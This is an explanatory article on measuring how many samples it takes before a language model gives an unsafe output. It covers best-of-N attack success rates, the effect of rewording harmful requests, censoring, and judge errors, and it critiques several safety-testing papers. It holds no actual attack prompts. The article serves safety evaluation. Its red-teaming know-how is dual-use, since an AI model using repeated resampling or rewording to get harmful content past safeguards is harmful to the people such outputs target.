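# How Many Samples Before a Language Model Produces an Unsafe Output: Measuring and Bounding the Time

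## What is being timed, and the basic arithmetic

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and in ordinary use the software picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different texts. A model may refuse to write a phishing email ninety-nine times and write it on the hundredth. A tester who asks once and gets a refusal cannot tell this model from one that would refuse every time.

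An output is one complete response to a prompt, and drawing a sample means generating one more output. The time to first unsafe output, T, is the number of outputs drawn for a prompt up to and including the first unsafe one. If the first two outputs are safe and the third is unsafe, T is 3. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) proposed using this count as a safety measure and called it time-to-unsafe-sampling.

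A setting called temperature controls how much the outputs vary. The model gives each token a raw score, and the software divides the scores by the temperature and converts them into probabilities with the softmax function. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives the formula. If the vocabulary has only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 0, the software picks the lower-scoring token about 2% of the time at temperature 0.5, 12% at temperature 1 and 27% at temperature 2. In the limit of zero temperature, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. Every draw then gives the same text, at least in principle, so T is 1 if that text is unsafe and infinite if it is safe.

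*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that every token has a positive probability at any temperature above zero. Any text within the length limit, including unsafe text, can therefore appear, but its probability may be too small to matter in practice. For example, nobody will ever see a text with a probability of one in 10^40. Some decoders also delete the least likely tokens before each draw, so a text that needs a deleted token cannot appear.

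A judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, also has to decide which outputs are unsafe. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, write the judge as a function that returns 1 for a harmful output and 0 for any other, and define "query-risk" as the probability of a 1 when the model answers a given query. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the same thing "elicitation probability". A plainer name is the unsafe probability, p, which is the chance that a single output drawn for a given prompt is unsafe. In one experiment, Angell and colleagues used a judge with five grades from 0 to 1 and counted 0.75 and above as harmful. With a threshold of 0.5, p would have been the same or larger for the same outputs. So p is specific to a combination of model, prompt,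 decoding settings and judge, and may change if any of them does.

### Independent draws at a fixed probability

Suppose that each draw starts afresh, so that the outputs are independent, and that p stays fixed. One draw is safe with probability 1 − p, and all of the first k draws are safe with probability (1 − p)^k. The risk at k, meaning the chance of at least one unsafe output in k samples, is what remains:

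risk at k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has probability p = 0.01 of producing an unsafe output, the chance of at least one unsafe output is 1% for one attempt and about 60% for 90. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that more attempts raise the success rate without making any single attempt more effective.

T equals k when the first k − 1 draws are safe and the next is unsafe, which has probability (1 − p)^(k−1) × p. This is the geometric distribution, which also describes the number of coin tosses up to and including the first head. Its mean is the sum of the probabilities that T exceeds 0, 1, 2 and so on, or 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)^2 + …, which equals 1/p. The median is the number of draws at which the probability of at least one unsafe output reaches one half. Solving (1 − p)^k = 1/2 gives k = ln 2 / −ln(1 −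 p), which is about 0.69/p for small p.

| p | Mean of T | Median of T | Risk at 100 | Risk at 10,000 | Risk at 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 69 | 63.4% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 6,932 | 1.0% | 63.2% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 1,000,000 | 693,147 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 63.2% |

The mean lies above the median because a few runs last very long. At p = 0.01, about one run in twenty ends within five draws, and about one in twenty has produced no unsafe output after 298. So a single observed T is a poor estimate of the mean, 1/p.

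In the bottom right corner, a million draws, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being unsafe, give one expected unsafe output. The chance of at least one is 63%, though people often misread an expected count of one as near certainty. If many testers each made a million draws, about 37% of them would see no unsafe output, another 37% would see exactly one, and 26% would see two or more. The average is still one because some testers see several.

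Angell and colleagues make this slip in a footnote. They consider a million queries a day, each with at least a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, and correctly get an average of at least one harmful output a day. But they then approximate the chance of at least one as the number of queries times the probability, which comes to 1. That shortcut is accurate only when the product is small. When the product is 0.1, the true risk is 9.5%, which is close enough for most purposes. When it is 1, the true risk is 63%, but the shortcut gives 100%. The same arithmetic applies to floods. A home in a "100-year" floodplain has a 1% chance of flooding in any year. Its chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage is 26%, according to the United States Geological Survey page *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, while the shortcut would give 30%.

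### One prompt, a set of prompts, and a deployment

Everything above concerns one prompt. Most published tests draw k samples for each prompt in a set and usually report the share of prompts that gave at least one unsafe output. Research on jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, calls this share the attack success rate. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) write it as ASR@N, for N independent attempts per prompt, in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. Its expected value is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^N over the prompts, where p_i is the probability that an attempt at prompt i gives an unsafe output.

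Nguyen and colleagues stress that the attack success rate is a fraction of prompts, not of responses. The two fractions can differ greatly. If 100 prompts each have p = 1%, a tester who draws 100 responses to each will catch about 63 of the prompts. If one prompt always fails and the other 99 never do, the average p is still 1%, but the tester will catch only that one prompt, however many responses they draw.

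Real prompt sets fall between these extremes. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) sampled 5,694 prompts five times each and then, in a separate run, 150 times each. For a Qwen model, the share of unsafe responses was nearly the same in both runs (7.50% and 7.54%), but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response rose from 771 (14%) to 1,554 (27%). If every prompt had the average p of 7.5%, about 32% of the prompts would have produced an unsafe response within five samples, and nearly all of them within 150. So p must vary a lot from prompt to prompt, and using the average in the one-prompt formula gives a badly wrong answer for the set.

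In a deployment most prompts differ, and many arrive only once. Jones and colleagues define the aggregate risk of n queries as the chance of at least one bad output when the model answers each query once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

If queries arrive independently and at random from a fixed population, the average p is enough to calculate the expected aggregate risk over n queries, which is 1 − (1 − average p)^n however unevenly the risk is spread across prompts. At the Qwen model's average, nine randomly chosen prompts answered once each give an even chance of an unsafe output. The chance is much lower for one randomly chosen prompt answered nine times, since even 150 draws per prompt produced an unsafe output for only 27% of the prompts. A real deployment's average may depend on rare prompts missing from every test set, so forecasting it is a separate problem.

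### Censoring and hazard

Every test has a sampling budget, the total number of outputs the tester can generate and judge. Suppose a tester makes five separate runs on one prompt, ending each at the first unsafe output or after 100 draws, whichever comes first. Three runs end with an unsafe output, at draws 3, 41 and 88. The other two produce 100 safe outputs each. Those two runs are censored, which means the tester knows only that T is greater than 100 for each.

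If the draws are independent and p is fixed, the standard estimate of p is the number of unsafe outputs divided by the total number of draws. Here that is 3 in 332, or about 0.9%, which implies a mean T of about 111. Averaging the run lengths instead gives 44 if the censored runs are left out and 66 if they are entered as 100. Both figures are too low for these data because the longest runs are either left out or cut short.

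Medical statisticians have long used survival analysis to handle the same difficulty in patients. In *Survival Analysis Part I*, a tutorial for cancer researchers, Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) describe a trial of 164 lung cancer patients, of whom 124 relapsed. For the other 40, the doctors knew only that no relapse had occurred by the time the study closed or they lost contact with the patient. In *Survival prediction models*, Suresh, Severn and Ghosh (2022) explain that the usual record contains the earlier of the event time and the censoring time, and whether the event occurred. They warn that excluding or ignoring the censored cases can bias the predictions. Davidov and colleagues apply this framework to language models, counting draws instead of days and treating the tester's limit as the end of the trial.

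The standard methods require that the stopping point carry no information about what would have happened next. Clark and colleagues give the example of patients who violate this condition by withdrawing from a trial because they are getting worse. Davidov and colleagues therefore let the limit on draws depend on the prompt but not on its outputs. The parallel with medicine is also imperfect because everyone dies eventually, whereas a model may be unable to produce an unsafe output for a given prompt. A tester can also start the same prompt again from the beginning, which is impossible with a patient.

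Survival analysis also defines the hazard, which here is the chance that the next output is unsafe given that all earlier ones were safe. At draw j, the hazard is h(j) = P(T = j | T ≥ j). The chance that the first j outputs are all safe is therefore the product (1 − h(1))(1 − h(2)) … (1 − h(j)). This formula, given in *Reduction techniques for survival analysis*, does not require a fixed p.

If draws are independent and p is fixed, the hazard is p at every draw. After 5,000 safe outputs, the next one is neither more nor less likely to be unsafe than the first was. The safe outputs do, however, change a tester's estimate of p.

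When prompts with different values of p are pooled, the hazard falls over repeated draws even if each prompt's p stays constant. Suppose half the prompts in a set have p = 0.1 and the other half have p = 0.001. The hazard for the whole set is about 5% on the first draw. Among the prompts that have produced no unsafe output after 50 draws, it is about 0.15%, because nearly all the prompts with p = 0.1 have already produced one. A falling hazard in pooled results is therefore weak evidence that repetition itself makes unsafe outputs less likely.

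### When draws depend on one another

Independence is often a reasonable assumption when software sends the same prompt afresh each time. It fits less well in three cases that Davidov and colleagues mention. A user may ask a chatbot to regenerate its reply, and the new reply may depend on earlier ones. An attacker may rewrite the prompt after each refusal. A model's external tools may also change over time.

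T is still well defined in all of these cases, because its definition requires only a sequence of outputs and a judge. But p alone no longer determines the distribution of T. Suppose a service stores its first reply to a prompt and returns the same text whenever the prompt comes back. If that first reply has a 1% chance of being unsafe, then so does each later reply taken by itself, as with independent draws at p = 0.01. Yet the risk of at least one unsafe reply in 100 requests with that prompt is 1%, not the 63% that independent draws would give, because T is either 1 or infinite.

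Dependence can also raise the risk. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested models in three-turn medical conversations with users who said they meant to treat themselves. Its measures include two hazards, the chance of an unsafe reply at the second turn given a safe first reply, and the chance at the third turn given two safe ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that the hazard is 1% at the first turn, 3% at the second and 9% at the third. The chance of at least one unsafe reply in the conversation is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.91, or 12.6%. Measuring only the first turn and applying the formula for a fixed p would give 3%.

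## Running a repeated-sampling test, and what such tests have found

In a repeated-sampling test, the tester sends the same prompt to a model many times, each time in a new conversation, and counts the unsafe outputs. The count means little unless the tester decides several things in advance and doesn't change them during the test.

### Setting up the test

The tester starts by choosing prompts, usually from a benchmark, a fixed set that researchers share. Near-duplicates make a set look larger than it is, so Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, removed them from two benchmarks of harmful requests and kept 876 prompts. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, took five prompts from each of 18 risk categories to keep the set balanced. A result for one prompt may not hold for a close paraphrase. Angell and colleagues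 had another model reword each harmful request 25 times, without trying to trick the target model. For one request, they estimated Qwen2.5-7B's probability of an unsafe output at 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the worst rewording.

The next things to specify are the model version, the system prompt, the temperature and the judge. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text, can change the result a lot. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* ran 313 harmful requests on Qwen 2.5 7B with and without a short safety instruction. Without the instruction, 36 requests produced an unsafe output within five draws and 57 did within 25, compared with 4 and 6 when it was included.

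The model's version is harder to identify when the tester uses the model through a commercial service. The same experiments used such a service, and the experimenters did not record the exact model revision, numerical precision or hardware. If a repeat of the test gave a different p, nobody could tell whether the model had changed.

The tester should also write down what counts as unsafe before looking at any outputs. Broadwater compared 9,000 outputs from Gemma 3N E4B with 9,000 from GPT-OSS-20B under three definitions. When only harmful outputs counted as unsafe, Gemma's rate was about 4 times GPT-OSS's. The ratio rose to 11 when answers that did not clearly refuse a harmful request also counted, and fell to 2.5 when gibberish was added as well. Even with a fixed definition, the judge can mislabel outputs (see the next section).

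The tester must then confirm that repeated calls give fresh draws, because a service may return a stored reply. A fixed random seed, the number that starts the software's sequence of random choices, can also make every call return the same output. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation* compared two separate runs, with different identifiers and times, prompt by prompt and draw by draw. Of 28,470 pairs of outputs, only 181 were identical for Qwen and 11 for Gemma.

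Identical text does not prove copying, however. Short refusals recur by chance, and greedy decoding should produce the same text each time. At temperature zero, Larsen got five identical responses for 73% of prompts from Llama 3.1 8B but for only 18% from Qwen 2.5 7B, probably because of tiny rounding differences in the graphics processors. A companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), reports exactly 100 unique samples for every prompt and temperature, including zero. This could mean 100 different texts, which would be surprising given Larsen's result, or 100 separate calls, which would not rule out copied text.

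Next, the tester should fix the number of samples per prompt, n, in advance. Stopping at the first unsafe output saves money and gives T directly, but it biases a simple estimate of p upward. If p is 1% and the tester estimates it from one such run as one divided by the number of draws, the estimate will average 4.7%, because short runs raise the average more than long runs lower it.

Finally, the tester stores every outcome in order, with the full text, the judge's raw score, the settings and the time. Another researcher can then apply a different judge or threshold, or calculate the risk for a smaller number of samples, without generating new outputs. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend that testers report the cumulative failure rate as the number of attempts grows, and that they compare attacks using the same number of responses for each.

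### More prompts or more samples per prompt

With a budget of 10,000 outputs, a tester could sample one output for each of 10,000 prompts or 100 outputs for each of 100 prompts. The better choice depends on what the tester wants to know.

For the average unsafe probability across a large population of prompts, one draw per prompt is best. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the variance of an average over N prompts with M responses each, when the total B = N × M is fixed:

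variance = (M × V_between + V_within) / B

For unsafe labels, V_between is the variance of p across prompts, and V_within is the average of p(1 − p), which measures the variation among responses to the same prompt. Raising M increases the variance whenever prompts differ. In the earlier population, where half the prompts have p = 0.1 and half have p = 0.001, the average p is 5.05%. Sampling 10,000 prompts once each gives a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 0.22 percentage points, while sampling 100 prompts 100 times each gives 0.54 points.

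This result assumes that new prompts take no effort to obtain and never run out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) shows what happens when they do run out, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Differences among questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the score, so adding new questions reduced error the most at first. Once a strategy that only added questions had used them all, its error stopped falling, and it was better to add different wordings from then on. MMLU is not a safety test, and the sources of variance may contribute in different proportions for harmful requests.

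To estimate T, a tester also needs to know whether the risk is spread evenly across prompts or concentrated in a few. An average leaves this out, and one draw per prompt cannot show it, so the tester has to sample the same prompts repeatedly.

One compromise is to sample every prompt a few times and then use the remaining draws where they will help most. *Position* (2025) suggests Neyman allocation, a rule from survey sampling that gives each prompt a share of the draws proportional to the standard deviation of its results, which the tester estimates from a small first round. When unsafe outputs are rare, this rule can miss them, because a prompt with no unsafe output in the first round has an estimated standard deviation of zero and gets no more draws. In the Qwen experiment with 5,694 prompts, 4,923 had no unsafe output in the first five draws. The rule would have given none of them more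 draws, including the 790 that produced an unsafe output in the separate run of 150.

*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) tests an alternative that chooses the next prompt after each result. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the method kept returning to prompts whose status was still unclear. After as many outputs as there were prompts, it had sampled only 26% of the prompts, and after three times as many outputs, it had sampled 76%. For the remaining prompts, the estimate depended entirely on assumptions made before the test.

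*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation* keeps the equal first round but then uses the content of the prompts to choose which ones to sample further. A classifier trained on the first five draws ranked the prompts that had not yet failed by their predicted likelihood of failing. For Qwen, 41% of the top tenth failed within 150 draws, compared with 16% of all the ranked prompts. The top tenth contained a quarter of the failures that the first round had missed for Qwen, and 19% of those it had missed for Gemma 3N E4B. A much simpler ranking, by similarity to prompts that had already failed, did nearly as well for Qwen.

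Drawing five outputs for every prompt, plus 150 for the top-ranked tenth, takes about 102,000 outputs, or 12% of what the experimenters generated for Qwen. This would have found 972 of the 1,561 prompts that failed in either run. The first round alone found 771, and choosing the second-round prompts at random would have raised the total to about 850, so the ranking accounts for only about 120 of the prompts found. Because the ranking picks risky prompts, their failure rate would overestimate the rate for the whole set. A tester who wants the overall rate would also need to draw many samples from some randomly chosen prompts.

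### Turning counts into risk at k

Suppose a tester has drawn n outputs for a prompt, found c of them unsafe, and wants to estimate the risk of at least one unsafe output in a smaller number of samples, k. Substituting c/n for p in the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives an estimate that is too low on average. The risk curve flattens as p rises, so an overestimate of p raises the estimated risk by less than an equally large underestimate lowers it.

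A better method uses the stored outputs directly. Imagine picking k of the n outputs at random, without putting any back. There are C(n, k) ways to do so, where C(n, k) is the number of different groups of k that n items can form. In C(n − c, k) of them, every output is safe. The share of groups with at least one unsafe output is therefore:

estimated risk at k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true risk. This is because any group of k independent draws is entirely safe with probability (1 − p)^k, and averaging over all the groups doesn't change the expected value. If fewer than k of the outputs are safe, no group is entirely safe and the estimate is 100%.

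With n = 100, c = 2 and k = 10, the ratio C(98, 10) / C(100, 10) simplifies to (90 × 89) / (100 × 99), or 0.809, so the estimated risk is 19.1%. The plug-in formula gives 1 − 0.98^10, or 18.3%. If the true p were 2%, the true risk at k = 10 would also be 18.3%, and the plug-in estimate would average about 17.6% over many tests.

The gap between the two estimates widens as k approaches n. With one unsafe output in 100 draws, the plug-in estimate of the risk at 100 is 63%, while the unbiased estimate is 100%. At k = n, the unbiased estimate is 100% if any unsafe output appeared and 0% otherwise, which makes it very noisy for one prompt, but averaging over hundreds of prompts removes much of the noise. The unbiased formula works only for k up to n. Estimating the risk at larger k requires a model of how p varies among prompts, which a later section covers.

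### What 10,000 samples per request found

Angell and colleagues ran the deepest of these tests. They tested five safety-trained, open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on the 313 requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. They drew 10,000 outputs per request from each model at temperature 1 and compared the results with a single greedy output per request.

| Model | Requests with a harmful output: greedy | Requests with at least one harmful output in 10,000 |
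|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, the greedy test found harmful answers to one of 313 requests, and the deep test found them for 56. The ranking of models also changed with depth. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples per request it answered more. This can happen when one model is likely to answer a few requests harmfully, which shows up early, while the other has a small chance of doing so on many requests, which shows up only with more samples. A safety ranking of models therefore needs to include the number of samples used.

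The table's two columns differ in temperature as well as in the number of draws, so the table does not isolate the effect of repetition. Some of the increase might appear in a single draw at temperature 1. An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues avoids this problem by keeping the temperature at 0.8. They sent 50 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to Llama 2-7B. Their model-based judge marked none of the requests as successful in the baseline test and 50% as successful after 100 responses per request. Under a cruder rule, which counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, the share rose from zero to 100%, but some of those responses were incoherent or off the subject. With 10,000 outputs per request, even a judge that is rarely wrong could mistakenly add many requests to the count.

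Even 10,000 samples can miss rare harmful outputs. The 82% of requests for which Olmo-3-7B produced no harmful output may include some with p = 1 in 10,000, along with others that are far safer. Estimating such small probabilities calls for importance sampling, which a later section explains.

### Seeds, temperature and three draws against 100

Larsen's study took far fewer samples per prompt but covered more prompts. It tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on the 876 harmful requests, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. This produced 20 outputs per request from each model, or 70,080 in all. A judge labelled each output as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

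Between 18% and 28% of the requests, depending on the model, received more than one label across the 20 outputs. The average across models was 24.9%, but much of this came from requests with some outputs labeled as refusal and others as partial compliance. When Larsen merged those two labels, the average fell to 11.4%. Counting only the five seeds at each temperature, the share of requests with mixed labels rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1.

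Unsafe outputs sometimes become less frequent as the sampling temperature rises. Larsen found the lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0%, at temperature 1, possibly because the text became less coherent. In Broadwater's experiments, the failure rate of GPT-OSS-20B fell from about 8% to 3% as the temperature rose from 0 to 0.8, while three other models changed little. Testers therefore cannot assume that the highest temperature is the worst case, and should use the temperature planned for deployment.

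Broadwater gave 90 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B, sampling each prompt three times and then 100 times, both at temperature 0. As expected, every model had fewer prompts with no failures at 100 draws than at three, since each extra draw is another chance to fail.

Broadwater is also wrong to attribute the difference between the two tests' average results to risk that shallow testing hides. The three-draw test gave Gemma 0.978 and GPT-OSS 0.989 on a scale where a safe output earns 1, an unclear refusal 0.5 and a harmful or incoherent output 0. In the 100-draw test, 19.5% of Gemma's outputs and 7.8% of GPT-OSS's were failures, and the labels give scores of about 0.88 and 0.92 on the same scale. Extra draws from the same prompts make an average more precise but don't systematically raise or lower it. Chance alone would hardly ever raise Gemma's score from 0.88 to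 0.978 in a sample of 270 outputs, so something other than depth must have differed between the tests. The larger experiment in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation*, which Broadwater co-authored, found the stable average that this reasoning predicts. Gemma's average failure rate was 0.63% with both five and 150 draws, while the number of failing prompts rose from 84 to 290.

### Whether 10 or 50 samples are enough

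Several of these papers recommend a modest number of samples. Larsen advises one sample for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and ten when a test mixes temperatures. Broadwater finds little benefit beyond 20 to 50 samples. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) concludes that moderate sampling is often enough to reveal most of the harmful behaviour observable in practice.

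Larsen's figure measures how often a small sample gives the same majority label as all 20 outputs for Llama 3.1 8B, so it doesn't measure T. One draw agreed 92.5% of the time, three draws 95.1% and ten draws 97.8%. Suppose a request produced 19 refusals and one harmful answer. The majority label is refusal, so a small sample that misses the harmful answer counts as correct. Yet if the true p is 5%, someone who asks 14 times is more likely than not to get a harmful answer.

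Larsen also reports that an attacker would need a median of two expected queries to get full compliance. That figure covers only the 454 of 3,504 prompt-model combinations in which full compliance appeared within 20 outputs. The other 87% are censored cases, and leaving them out greatly understates the typical wait.

Broadwater's range of 20 to 50 samples is where an estimated failure rate stops changing much, and Broadwater suggests stopping a test once the estimate settles. This rule stops the test too early when failures are rare. If p is 1%, the chance of 50 safe outputs in a row is about 61%. The running estimate would then stay at zero throughout and appear settled.

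The argument from diminishing returns has a similar flaw. Each draw adds less risk than the one before it, whatever the value of p, so a flattening curve does not show that the test has found nearly everything. The table gives the chance that a test of one prompt catches at least one unsafe output, assuming independent draws.

| Samples | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
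| 3 | 27% | 3% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 39% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |
| Samples needed for a 95% chance | 29 | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |

Fifty samples are therefore more than enough to catch a prompt that fails one time in ten, but too few to reliably catch one that fails one time in a hundred. A tester should choose the number of samples, n, based on the smallest failure rate, p, that would matter in use. It takes about 3/p samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

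Nearly all of these findings come from small open-weight models, with at most about 20 billion parameters. The only commercial model is GPT-4o, from 2024, in Broadwater's comparison. The arithmetic applies to any model, but the percentages may not carry over to the frontier models of 2026, which are much larger and often have separate safety filters. In *HarmProfile*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected over 80,000 harmful outputs from 23 frontier models in 13 families, so such outputs are clearly obtainable. But estimating p from harmful outputs also requires the number of safe outputs drawn along the way.

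## When the judge makes mistakes

A judge can flag a safe output, which is a false alarm, or pass an unsafe one, which is a miss. To keep track of both, let p now mean the chance that an output is truly unsafe, as a careful person applying the tester's definition would decide. Let f be the false-alarm rate, the chance that the judge flags a safe output, and let s be its sensitivity, the chance that it flags an unsafe one. The chance that the judge flags the next output is then:

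q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose the probability p that an output is unsafe is 1 in 10,000, and the judge flags every unsafe output but also flags safe ones at a rate f of 1 in 1,000. The judge classifies a single sample correctly at least 99.9% of the time, but the probability q that it flags a sample is about 0.0011, or eleven times p. The median time to the first flagged output is therefore 630 samples, compared with 6,932 to the first unsafe one, and about ten out of eleven first flags are false.

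More sampling doesn't improve those odds. If the draws are independent, the first flag is as likely to be false at draw 5,000 as at draw 5. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes the same limit in programming, where a model writes programs until one passes a set of automatic tests. If the tests sometimes pass a wrong program, generating more programs can't lower the chance that the accepted one is wrong, so accuracy has a ceiling however much computing is used. For safety tests, the problem grows as models improve, because p falls while f may stay the same.

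### How low the false-alarm rate has to be

Nguyen and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses. With 50 responses per request, this judge would count 39.5% of requests as successful attacks even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

Rates of that size do occur. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text-safety service on English text about scams, bullying and similar harms. The service flagged 1.3% of the harmless cases and caught 88.6% of the harmful ones. At a false-alarm rate of 1.3%, a perfectly safe model has an even chance of being flagged at least once within 53 draws. Plain refusals may be easier to judge than the texts in that test, so the false-alarm rate for a model that mostly refuses could be much lower.

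A test that draws many outputs per request needs a judge that very rarely flags safe ones. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 outputs per request and reported at least one harmful output for 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe output in 50,000 could have produced about the same figure even if the model had never produced a harmful output. This doesn't show that the figure is wrong, but checking the judge's error rate is a hard way to rule the possibility out. Someone would have to read about 150,000 safe outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one false alarm at that rate. Reading the flagged outputs for the 56 requests concerned would be far quicker.

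These calculations assume that f is the same for every prompt. If an average f of 0.1% came entirely from 1% of the prompts, each with a rate of 10%, deep sampling would wrongly flag only that 1%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit that compared several judges with human labels, found that judge accuracy does vary a lot from request to request.

### Which way a bound moves

If a judge's only errors are false alarms, it still flags every unsafe output, so the first flag never comes later than the first unsafe output. If the flagged time has a 90% chance of being at least some number of draws, T has at least a 90% chance of the same. A lower bound on the flagged time is therefore also valid for T, though very conservative. In the example above, the 90% bound is 96 draws for the flagged time and 1,054 for T.

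Misses have the opposite effect and make the bound too high. Suppose the judge makes no false alarms but catches only half of the unsafe outputs. With p still at 1 in 10,000, the 90% bound on the flagged time is 2,108 draws, but the chance that T is at least that long is only 81%. A tester who relied on this bound would put the risk of an unsafe output before that draw at 10%, when it is 19%.

The judge's misses weaken the bound only slightly if they are evenly spread. With the 88.6% sensitivity in *SITO*, a bound stated at 90% would hold about 89% of the time. Misses are much more harmful if the unsafe outputs for some prompt take a form that the judge never recognises, because the flagged time is then infinite however short T is. The service in *SITO* caught 94% of the harmful cases written by Claude models but only 19 of the 28 written by a Qwen model, so its average sensitivity is a poor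 predictor of its sensitivity to a new model's harmful outputs.

Most judges both raise false alarms and miss unsafe outputs. If false alarms are more common than misses, which is likely when unsafe outputs are rare, the first flag tends to come earlier than the first unsafe output. In the example, false alarms would outnumber misses twenty to one even if the judge caught only half of the unsafe outputs.

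When the behaviour is common, the judge's misses can distort the measured rate more than its false alarms do. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) measured how often models gave answers that followed a state's position. Its judge had a false-alarm rate of at most 1.5% but missed many such answers, so the paper reports its measured rate of 10.91% as a minimum. For a rare behaviour with a p of 1 in 10,000, a false-alarm rate of 1.5% would be 150 times p.

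If a method treats a judge's labels as the truth, the judge's mistakes carry over into the results. Davidov and colleagues treat a toxicity classifier's labels this way, so their bounds apply to the first output the classifier flags. Feng and colleagues define success for a particular combination of attacker, model and judge, so their forecasts for larger numbers of attempts also include the judge's errors.

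### One hundred answers under four judges

The experiment in which Nguyen and colleagues put 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2-7B, 100 times each, shows how far judges can disagree.

| Judge | What counts as a success | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal keywords | The answer contains no phrase from a list of refusals | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | The risk score is above 0.5 | 80% |
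| Qwen3-30B with the StrongREJECT instructions | The answer is not a refusal and is specific and convincing enough to score above 0.5 | 50% |
| Informal manual review | The reader considers it a success | About 42% |

Incoherent outputs account for part of the gap. Some of these string together words from the request without answering it, and under the keyword rule, one such output in 100 draws is enough to count the request as a success. With enough draws, the keyword rate would approach 100% for any model that occasionally produces such outputs. Under the StrongREJECT instructions, the judge should treat an answer with no specific, relevant information as a refusal, which sets its score to zero.

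The 50% figure would not be convincing alone, because a judge with a 0.7% false-alarm rate could produce it from a harmless model. The manual review is the main evidence that most of these successes are real. Nguyen and colleagues report that it largely agreed with the Qwen3 judge on the cases the judge had counted as successes. But they call the review subjective, and they did not check the judge against independent labels or repeat the experiment. With 50 requests, the gap between 50% and 42% is only four requests.

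### Reading the flagged outputs

The most direct remedy is for a person to read the flagged outputs in order until they find one that is truly unsafe. In the worked example, they would read 11 outputs on average, compared with 10,000 without the judge. Generation has to continue after the first flag, which is another reason to fix the number of samples in advance.

A test with 313 requests and 10,000 outputs per request would give about 3,100 false alarms if the judge's false-alarm rate f is 1 in 1,000, and about 41,000 if it is 1.3%.

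Readers make mistakes too. If a reader wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms, about one in three confirmed outputs in the worked example will still be safe. A second reader can check the confirmed outputs with little extra work.

Some testers instead use a sample of human labels to adjust the success rate downward. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies the attack success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged outputs that people consider harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest raw success rate had the lowest after this correction. That attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so the judge has many chances to flag a harmless output by mistake.

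Multiplying the attack success rate by the judge's precision can overcorrect, because precision is measured per output and the attack success rate per request. Suppose the judge flags ten outputs for one request, and each has a 30% chance of being truly harmful. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is harmful is 97%, but multiplying by precision counts the request as only 30% of a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged outputs per request, which avoids much of this problem if someone reads them.

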